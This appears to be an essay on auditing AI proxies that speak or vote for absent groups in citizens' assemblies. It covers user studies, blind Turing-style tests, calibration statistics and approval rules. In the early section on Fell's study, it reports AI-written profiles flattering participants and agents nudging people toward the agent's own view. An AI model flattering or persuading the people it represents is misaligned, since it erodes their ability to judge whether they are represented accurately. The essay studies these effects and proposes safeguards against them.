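Fell worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents that would represent them on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and had the agent updated where the answers clearly differed. Participants and their agents then separately answered questions about new scenarios. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented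 their preferences well, and one disagreed.

The answers to the new scenarios were much less reassuring. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, while others almost never did. The agents never chose "neither", as people sometimes did, and they gave "strong" answers more often. On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when little renewable power was available, every agent that took the opposite side from its person was in favour. Twelve people are too few to show how common these errors are. But the participants hadn't seen how their agents did on the new scenarios, so they based their approval on an interview in which the worst answers had already been fixed.

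Fixing an answer can also create a new error. One participant opposed a social tariff, a cheaper energy rate for struggling households, so this view was added to the agent's description. The agent then opposed a later proposal that involved such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about that proposal.

Fell suggests several reasons for the excess trust. One is the Barnum effect, in which people accept a description that would fit almost anyone as specific to them. The descriptions were also flattering. For example, one said the person strongly identified with "being humble and modest", and some participants were torn between enjoying the praise and correcting it. Participants had also helped build the agents and may have wanted them to succeed.

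People can also move towards the agent's view. One participant thought a social tariff should encourage households to use power at cheaper times. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to do so, and the participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The participant's thinking may have improved, but that isn't evidence that the agent had predicted the change. Experiments summarised by Stanford University (2025) found that political messages written by AI can be as persuasive as those written by people. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 points even when an agent spoke for them. Some of this may be the ordinary instability of survey answers, which the experiment didn't measure because no group simply answered twice. Even so, people who judge an agent afterwards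 may no longer hold the view it was supposed to express.

An auditor can guard against persuasion by having members write down their own answer before they see the proxy's. To measure how much the proxy's statement sways members, the auditor has a random half read it before answering. If 36 per cent of tenants support the plan when they answer first and 50 per cent do when they read first, reading the statement probably raised support by about 14 points.

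The Barnum effect needs a different control. In this invented example, each tenant also sees some statements that weren't written for her, and she says whether each statement represents her view without knowing where it came from.

| Statement | Tenants who say it represents them |
|---|---|
| The tenant's own words from two weeks earlier | 85% |
| Her proxy's statement | 79% |
| The proxy statement of another tenant on the same side | 73% |

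An approval rate of 79 per cent sounds impressive, but 73 per cent would have approved of somebody else's proxy. The personal proxy closes only half of the gap between a stranger's proxy and the tenant's own words:

(79 − 73) ÷ (85 − 73) = 50%

The first row may be below 100 per cent. In a user study in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), 19 people rated whether they would have written certain posts. Most of the posts came from language models, but two were the person's own. The researchers excluded seven of the 19 for failing to recognise their own posts as probably theirs. The instructions had said that AI wrote all the posts, which may have misled them. It would be better to keep such people in the analysis, because their mistakes show how accurate this kind of judgement can be.

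### Blind tests

Members can also try to tell the proxy's statements from those of real members. This resembles the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, in which people write as supporters of a view they reject and real supporters try to spot the impostors.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a large test among people, using data from 2019. 902 American Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and about half of them were pretending. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning a bonus for correct guesses. These readers did no better than chance, even on statements about their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A statistical model got about 70 per cent right, so the fakes did differ from the real statements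 in ways that readers missed. A newer study, reported in Petrova's *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (2026), also found that people generally understand views they disagree with quite well.

A language model that passed the same test would therefore show only that it can write what an ordinary political opponent can. Short prepared statements are easy to fake, partly because nobody can ask a follow-up question.

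Conversation gives judges more evidence. *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) comes closest to testing whether language models can pass as members of a group. In 932 rounds of chat, 230 people guessed whether their partner was a local and whether it was a person or a model. They usually judged the models to be non-local, citing vague descriptions of places and a lack of personal memories. A tenant could similarly test a proxy by asking which room gets cold first. However, the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better at inventing such details.

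How well the judges know the person also matters. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several simulations on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Seven acquaintances and five strangers then ranked the real and simulated replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. The acquaintances put the real reply first most often, but the strangers judged some of the simulations more likely. Similarly, an assembly of homeowners may be convinced by a tenants' proxy that tenants themselves would find inaccurate.

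A larger model may have done better in a test reported in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). Friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with that person and an AI imitation at the same time, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. This isn't significantly different from guessing, but it is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. The chats covered problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, which reveal more about how someone talks than about their political views.

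In another ten rounds, the AI and a friend both imitated the real person, and the judges chose the AI over the friend in seven. Ten rounds are too few to establish much, but including a human impostor is useful because a blind test is informative only if the judges can detect people who don't belong to the group. For example, tenants could judge statements by tenants, by the proxy and by homeowners posing as tenants.

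| Statements by | Judged to be a tenant's, test 1 | Judged to be a tenant's, test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 70% | 70% |
| The proxy | 68% | 68% |
| Homeowners posing as tenants | 69% | 45% |

The proxy gets the same score in both tests. In test 1 the score means little, because the tenants can't detect the homeowners either. In test 2 the tenants can detect the homeowners, so the score is reasonable evidence that the proxy's arguments sound like a tenant's.

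### A protocol for the tenants' proxy

The judges should be a random sample of tenants rather than leaders of the tenants' union, who may have unusually firm ideas about what a tenant ought to say. No judge should have supplied data for the proxy or written any of the statements. If the auditor wants to know how well the proxy represents older disabled tenants, people from that group have to judge the statements made on their behalf.

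With 60 judges reading 21 statements each, seven from each source, the auditor gets 420 judgements per source. If the judgements were independent, that would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two sources. Some judges are more suspicious than others, so the judgements aren't quite independent and a few more judges would help. The auditor should use about 100 different statements from each source, because with only seven, one odd text could decide the result. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people judging news articles became less accurate after about 30 in a row. Few of their participants can have reached that point, since they averaged just over two judgements each, but 21 is still a sensible limit.

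The judges should know that some statements come from AI or from impostors, but not which ones or how many. The staff who hand out the statements shouldn't know the sources either. People's beliefs about the source can affect their judgement. According to Stanford University, participants were more open to opposing arguments when they thought AI had written them. *A moral Turing test* (2026) examined how belief about the source affects agreement, and found that people could identify the source of a justification more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time.

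The auditor also has to make the statements similar in length, correct every statement's spelling and include equal numbers for and against the plan from each source. Otherwise judges might identify the proxy by its punctuation or the side it takes. But with the sides balanced, the test can't show whether the proxy has the right mix of opinions. A proxy that speaks for 90 supporters and 10 opponents could pass even though only 36 per cent of tenants support the plan, so a blind test can't replace the survey.

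After each guess, the judge marks the passage that most influenced it and says what a tenant would have put differently. The auditor sorts these comments into factual errors, reasons that tenants don't hold, wrong emphasis and unnatural style. If a proxy is used only to suggest arguments, unnatural style is acceptable but invented grievances are not. Once the makers have corrected the proxy, the auditor needs new judges and new statements, since a proxy can learn to satisfy the people who corrected it.

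### Before and after deliberation

Suppose a proxy forecasts that a tenant will say, "I support the plan now that I know I can't be evicted." If she opposes the plan today, she should reject this statement, even if she will say it after a day of discussion. Asking members to endorse a proxy's statements before they deliberate therefore tests whether the proxy tracks their current opinions. To test whether it tracks their considered views, the auditor has to wait to ask until members have attended the reference meeting and privately filled in the final questionnaire.

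The auditor should also withhold the proxy's statements from members until after the meeting. A tenant who has already read a polished argument written in her name may repeat it in her group and persuade others, and the meeting will then seem to confirm the proxy's forecast.

If the tenant rejects the statement before the meeting and endorses it afterwards, the proxy has predicted her change of mind. If she endorses it before and rejects it afterwards, the proxy has described an opinion she gave up. If she endorses it both times, even though her own answer has changed from "oppose" to "support", the statement is probably too vague to count as a prediction. Her later endorsement doesn't authorise the proxy to vote for her, because she gave it only after hearing the arguments herself.

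### People who cannot be asked

Some people can answer now but may not be able to later. In the workshops described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants trained an AI agent to act as their proxy in decisions about their future medical care. An auditor can run all the checks above while the participants are well, but nobody can check whether they would still want the same treatment once they are ill and unable to speak.

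Children can often be asked for their views. A ten-year-old can say whether her bedroom is cold and what she would dislike about building work. A baby can't tell an auditor these things yet, and if the auditor asks her in twenty years, she will have grown up in a flat that the council did or didn't insulate, which may have affected her opinion.

A proxy for people not yet born has no settled set of opinions to match, because today's decisions affect who will be born and what they will be used to. More data or a better model can't solve this.

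An auditor can still test for consistency, either by rewording the question or by changing the case. If a proxy for the tenants of 2060 objects to leaving them a repair bill for insulation, it should also object to leaving them an equal bill for a car park. A proxy that fails such tests is unreliable even as an advocate, but one that passes may just be repeating the model's default stance.

The makers should also disclose what the proxy assumes, such as that the buildings will still be standing in 2060, that heating will be expensive and that a benefit in 2060 counts as much as one today. The auditor then reverses each assumption in turn and runs the proxy again. If the proxy opposes the plan when the assumption is that the buildings will be demolished in 2045, the assembly should ask the city's engineers about demolition instead of debating what future tenants want.

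Finally, human advocates can review the proxy's case. For young children, these might be a paediatrician, a children's ombudsman and a parent who opposes the plan. They should write down the interests they think are at stake before they read the proxy's case, since several of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own. The auditor can then look for interests the proxy left out and assumptions the advocates disagree about. The advocates' approval shows that informed people find the case reasonable, but like the students who approved of the empty chair, they aren't the people being represented. The assembly's papers should therefore present the result as an argument, list its assumptions and reviewers, and leave out any invented name or life story.

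## Correcting the proxy with a small human sample and deciding whether to use it

An auditor who finds an error in a proxy can sometimes correct it with answers from a calibration sample. When the audit concerns considered views, the sample must be people who have deliberated, so it is usually small. The invented example below follows one audit from the first survey to the decision about whether to use the proxy.

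### Thirty carers

A citizens' assembly is considering whether its city should replace day centres for disabled and older people with a monthly payment to the relatives who care for them. Only two of the assembly's 60 members are carers, because most carers can't leave home for a weekend. The organisers have built a proxy from a register of 8,000 carers. It predicts each carer's support for the payment, on a scale of 0 to 10, before and after the assembly's briefing. The agreed target is what carers would think after a one-day meeting.

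The proxy estimates current opinion well. A survey of 400 carers finds average support of 5.3, and the proxy's figure is 5.45, within the survey's margin of error of about 0.25. The auditor then invites a random sample of carers to a meeting, paying for someone to look after their relatives, and 30 come.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 carers | 5.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| Proxy, for the same 30 | 5.25 | 3.9 | −1.35 |
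| Proxy, for all 8,000 | 5.45 | 4.1 | −1.35 |

The carers' individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the 95 per cent margin for their average change is:

margin = 1.96 × 2 ÷ √30 ≈ 0.7

The true average change among carers therefore probably lies between −0.9 and +0.5. The proxy's forecast of −1.35 is outside that range, so 30 people are enough to show that it is wrong. The gap of 1.15 points is the same as Gemini's in the test by Wali and Tayyab, and a sample of 30 would detect a gap that large nearly nine times in ten. If the carers' answers had varied as much as the Dallas voters' did, the margin would have been about 1 point and the gap would have been much easier to miss.

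The sample can't show whether the carers changed their minds at all. Reducing the margin of error to 0.2 points would take 350 to 400 people. Even then, a true change of 0.2 would be distinguishable from zero in only about half of such samples. Detecting it with 80 per cent probability would take almost 800 people.

A sample of thirty carers is large enough to reject the proxy's forecast of change but too small to correct it by rescaling. Dividing the carers' change by the proxy's gives a scaling factor of 0.15, but the true factor could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The proxy may have overstated a small fall in support, or it may have predicted a fall when support rose slightly.

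### Adding back the average error

The auditor can still correct the proxy's estimate of carers' final opinion. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023 and which resembles a much older technique in survey statistics. Sociologists who combine human answers with a language model's predictions in this way call it a mixed-subjects design. It starts with the average prediction for everyone and adds the average error in the sample:

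corrected average = (1/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (y − f)

Here f is the proxy's prediction and y a person's real answer. The first sum covers all N people on the register, and the second covers the n people in the sample. For the carers:

4.1 + (4.9 − 3.9) = 5.1

The proxy can be badly biased without biasing the result. If its answers are all one point too low, the human sample shows the error and the formula adds the point back. The sample must be drawn at random from the same population, and the proxy must not have been trained on the sample's answers.

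Rearranging the sum shows how little the proxy contributes:

4.9 + (4.1 − 3.9) = 5.1

The estimate is the 30 carers' own average plus an adjustment for the luck of the draw. The proxy predicts that these carers are 0.2 points less favourable than carers in general, so the formula moves their average up by 0.2. Whether this makes the estimate more precise depends on its variance:

variance = Var(f) ÷ N + Var(y − f) ÷ n

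The variance of the human average alone is Var(y) ÷ n. With thousands of predictions, the first term is close to zero, and the correction helps only if the proxy's errors vary less than people's answers do. Suppose the carers' answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the predictions have one of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.2. The variance of the errors is then 6.25 + 4 − 2 × 0.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 8.25, compared with 6.25 for the answers. An estimate from 30 carers and the proxy is therefore about as precise as one from 23 carers alone.

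The remedy is to give the adjustment a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the sample)

The best weight with many predictions is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.2 × 2.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. The estimate becomes 4.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 4.95. With that weight, the calibration sample is worth:

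effective sample = n ÷ (1 − correlation²)

A proxy with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to adding about 4 per cent more carers to the sample, or roughly one carer, and narrows the margin on the final average only from 0.89 to 0.88. A correlation of 0.6 is equivalent to adding 56 per cent, or about 17 carers, and narrows the margin to 0.72. If each participant costs the city 300 euros, the weaker proxy saves about 375 euros, which may not cover the cost of setting it up.

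Even that small gain assumes that the auditor knows the best weight, but in practice the auditor has to estimate it from the same 30 people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with an estimated weight and normally distributed answers, the proxy helps only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), or about 0.19 for 30 people. The table applies the paper's formula to three correlations.

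| Correlation | Best weight known | Weight estimated from all 30 | Weight estimated by cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4% | +0.4% | −3% |
| 0.4 | +19% | +14% | +8% |
| 0.6 | +56% | +46% | +36% |

Cross-fitting means splitting the sample in two, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the results. It loses some precision but avoids overstating certainty. When Mani and colleagues estimated the weight and the average from the same 20 cases in a dataset of protein structures, their intervals contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the real labels alone.

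### Gains on real surveys

Researchers who tried the correction on real surveys found small gains. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers to correct four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions covered Americans' diets, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by between 35 and 86 per cent, depending on the simulation method. The weighted correction reduced this to between 3 and 5 per cent.

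The corrected estimate was unbiased mainly because of the 100 people, whose own average would also have been unbiased. Adding the models' predictions increased the effective sample by only 1 to 7 per cent on average. The largest increase was 14 per cent, for diet, where the personas drew on what people had eaten on an earlier day. Giving the predictions full weight reduced the effective sample by 32 to 43 per cent.

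Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census-type records for about three million people as the register. The best language-model predictions added less than 3 per cent on average, while conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey rounds added 7 to 12 per cent. Gains were larger for health than for opinions, which age, income and education predict less well.

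The language models did have an advantage over statistical models when there were few human answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers, and a statistical model needed nearly 1,000 human answers to match that. An assembly's question is usually new, so this may be the more relevant comparison, though health is an unusually easy subject.

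Simulated responses also add little to a larger human sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275.

The correlations implied by these gains were probably between about 0.16 and 0.35. An auditor with a sample of 30 people needs a correlation of at least 0.19 to benefit. A proxy no better than the average language model in the study by Wei and Zhu would therefore make the carers' estimate slightly worse. Newer models or long interviews could raise the correlation, but the auditor would have to measure it.

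None of these studies corrected a forecast of what people think after deliberating. The closest was *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o agents repeated experiments where people made foreign-policy decisions alone or after group discussion. The agents got the direction of the experimental effect right in five of six group comparisons. The researchers tested the correction on the individual experiments. With a quarter of the human answers, the average error was 0.085 when the agents' answers were given an estimated weight, 0.100 when they were given full weight and 0.086 with human data alone.

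The correction also doesn't reliably fix a skewed sample. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately drew too many people of one kind, adding the agents' predictions reduced the error in only 41 per cent of draws and increased it on average. Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not by itself correct for people who refuse to take part. If the carers who came were those with the most help at home, the corrected 4.95 has the same problem as the original 4.9.

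Carers' own earlier answers may predict their final answers better than the proxy does. If opinions vary as much before the meeting as after it, the figures in the example imply a correlation of 0.68 between carers' earlier and final answers. If the auditor then puts the 400 survey answers into the formula in place of the proxy's predictions, the margin falls from 0.89 to about 0.68, as if roughly 50 carers had attended. Real opinions can be much less stable, as they were in the online polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, so the gain could be much smaller. But an auditor who already has the survey should try this before paying for a proxy.

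### When rescaling works

Adding back the average error corrects one figure for one question, but a proxy that will answer new questions needs a correction that also works for those. When a proxy overestimates how much members' views change, Wali and Tayyab suggest holding a small deliberative poll on the subject and using it to scale down the predicted changes. This works if the proxy exaggerates by about the same ratio every time. If it predicts changes of 3, 6 and 9 points where members change by 1, 2 and 3, multiplying each prediction by a third corrects all of them.

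We can use their published results for Gemini to check whether its ratio was that steady. Across the five statements about the other party, the best single factor is 0.29. It reduces Gemini's average error per statement from 1.34 points to 0.52, which beats the 0.62 from predicting no change. But that factor comes from the same five statements. If we calculate it from four statements, apply it to the fifth, and repeat this for each statement, the average error is 0.71, which is worse than predicting no change. Five statements are very few, and a steadier proxy could pass the same test.

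If a proxy predicts change in the wrong direction, multiplying its prediction by a positive number can't correct it, so the best factor that isn't negative is zero, which predicts no change. A negative factor would reverse the prediction, and the best factor for GPT-5.1's answers to the five statements is −0.30. Using a negative factor elsewhere would make sense only if GPT-5.1 always got the direction wrong. It didn't on most policy questions, so the factor would reverse many forecasts that had the right direction. Wali and Tayyab recommend not deploying a model that reverses the direction of change on questions about identity, and this is sound advice for any use that depends on how opinions change.

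### Questions and groups the correction has not seen

A correction that works on the calibration sample may only have fitted chance patterns in it. The auditor should therefore set aside some questions and some people before estimating the correction, and use them only for the final test. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 74 of 1,466 South Koreans who had rated claims about COVID-19. For the others, the model predicted an average rating for false claims of 1.57 on a four-point scale, when the true figure was 2.04. Using the same 74 people as the calibration sample raised the estimate only to 1.58. A model that has memorised people's answers makes almost no errors on them, so a correction estimated from those errors is close to zero.

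The auditor may therefore have to choose between using human answers to train the proxy and using them to correct it. With a fixed number of answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the best estimates by using most of them for correction. But correction doesn't always help. One of the prompted simulators that Choi and colleagues tested was already almost exactly right, and correction moved its estimate slightly away from the truth, presumably because the 74 people used to correct it were an imperfect sample.

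One correction for everybody can also leave large errors within groups. Suppose six of the 30 carers look after a disabled child. The auditor could calculate a separate correction for them, but if errors vary as much as in the example, its margin of error would be about 2.3 points either way. Differences in how groups respond are especially hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues examined 108 possible links between a personal characteristic and the effect of an experiment, and found six that were significant among people. The agents reproduced none of these six and showed eleven others. A correction for all carers is therefore no evidence about carers of children, whom the audit lists as untested.

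No standard sample size makes a correction safe. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) points out that the number of people needed depends on the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup the estimate is for, among other things. If the audit covers several questions, the auditor also has to decide, before any answers arrive, how many people should answer each one. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies this problem. It makes sense to ask every carer in the sample the question the assembly will vote on and to divide the remaining questions among them.

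### Other ways to fill the seat

A flawed proxy may still be better than the assembly's alternatives. To check, the auditor can work out what each alternative implies about carers' considered view and compare that with the 30 carers' average. The table continues the invented example.

| Source | Estimate | Distance from 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty seat (the assembly's own average) | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| The two carers in the assembly | 7.5 | 2.6 |
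| Director of a carers' charity | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Survey of 400, assuming no change | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Uncorrected proxy | 4.1 | 0.8 |

If the seat stays empty, the assembly in effect decides as though carers agreed with everyone else. It could instead give its two carers more weight, to match carers' share of the population. This takes little effort, and both carers have taken part in the real deliberation. But the margin of error for an average of two people is about 3.5 points, and giving them more weight doesn't reduce it.

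The proxy does better than the charity director here. It is not clearly worse than the survey, because the 4.9 has a margin of 0.9. Comparing average errors over many questions would give a more reliable ranking. The director should write down her estimates before anyone sees the carers' answers, just as the proxy's makers have to finalize their settings in advance.

Human stand-ins are less accurate than their confidence or closeness might suggest. In *Inaccurate politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023) asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate public support for policy proposals. The politicians made large errors, regularly got the majority's position wrong even among their own party's voters, and did hardly better than ordinary citizens. Politicians also tend to assume that voters share their own preferences, much as a model falls back on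 its default stance.

Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient have a similar task, but for someone they know. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the stand-ins predicted their answers. The stand-ins were right 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Those chosen by the patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies of planning for dementia, in which agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71.

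Like a proxy's accuracy, these percentages need to be compared with a baseline. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, stand-ins correctly predicted 96 per cent of patients' answers about whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been slightly more accurate. When predicting whether patients would join one type of clinical trial, the stand-ins did no better than chance.

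It isn't clear how to make human stand-ins more accurate. The review of 16 studies found no significant benefit from earlier conversations about treatment, and *I Wish I Knew* describes similar results. But in a small 1997 study, stand-ins who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher were more accurate than those who didn't. Part of the problem may be that people can't entirely set aside their own wishes, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes. A charity director could listen to recordings of carers before estimating their views, and the auditor could check whether this improved the estimates.

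The medical figures aren't directly comparable with a proxy's score on an opinion survey, because the questions and answer options differ, but they do show that an auditor shouldn't assume a human advocate is accurate. Still, carers can complain to the charity's director, and assembly members can ask her how she knows what carers think.

The assembly can also use an advocate and a proxy together. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using an algorithm to predict the patient's preferences, but a major theme was that the stand-in should decide how to use the prediction.

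### The decision

An auditor should set the required results before the tests and apply them separately to each use.

| Decision | Results required |
|---|---|
| Let the proxy raise arguments | The facts are correct. Members say they hold the reasons or take them seriously. The list includes the concerns members raise most often, including those of minorities. Listeners know that a model wrote the arguments. |
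| Let it inform the assembly of members' views | On held-out questions, it beats a survey, the no-change baseline and simple statistics. Its error is within the agreed limit for every group it describes. The assembly sees the margin of error and the estimate from human answers alone. |
| Let it vote | It meets both sets of requirements above. Members have agreed to it. It gives the right outcome under the actual voting rule, including on questions where members change their minds or disagree with the model's default stance. Rewording doesn't change its vote, its influence matches its constituents' share, and a named person can overrule it. |
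| Do not use it | It invents facts or grievances, a cheaper source does the job better, or the organisers would use it to avoid inviting people who could come. |

For the carers, the auditor approves the proxy only for raising arguments, provided that carers recognise them, because its forecast of change was wrong and it hasn't been more accurate than the survey. The assembly's papers should instead report the survey average of 5.3 and the average of 4.9 from the 30 carers who deliberated, with the margin of error for each. Since 4.9 ± 0.9 includes values on both sides of the midpoint, it is unclear whether carers would lean for or against the payment after a day's study, but a proxy with a vote would have voted no.

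To correct a voting proxy's position on a question, the auditor needs answers from members who have already deliberated on that question. The organisers could base the vote on those answers alone and lose little precision. The proxy is therefore useful mainly on questions that no members have deliberated on, where the auditor has to trust that it will be as accurate as it was on past questions. That may be reasonable if the proxy has predicted the results of many similar meetings, but not after a single meeting of 30 people.

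### What the audit report discloses

An audit report should give enough detail for readers to repeat the audit. Cummins lists choices such as the model, its settings, the content of the prompt, how often the model answers and whether anyone rescales the results. The report should give all of these, along with how many set-ups the makers tried before choosing one. It should also state the exact target, how many people refused to take part, which groups nobody tested, the results before and after correction, and who paid for the audit.

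An audit should record the exact version of a model, because companies sell several versions under names such as "Claude" and "GPT". Wali and Tayyab recorded the version, provider and settings for every model they tested. They also warn that companies can filter or alter a model's output without users knowing. An organiser should therefore repeat a few of the audit's questions shortly before each use and stop if the answers have changed by more than they normally vary.

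The report also needs an expiry date. The notice for the carers' proxy might read:

> We approve this proxy only for suggesting arguments to the assembly on day centres. It may not vote or report carers' level of support. We tested model version X, with the prompts and settings in the annex, in May 2027. Thirty carers took part in a one-day meeting, and 70 others declined. We did not test how well the proxy represents carers of disabled children. This approval ends on 30 November 2027, or earlier if the model, the prompts or the city's proposal changes.

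The six-month period is a judgement, since no study has measured how long such an approval stays valid. If the city doubles the proposed payment in July, the approval ends then, because carers may have different reasons for or against the new offer.
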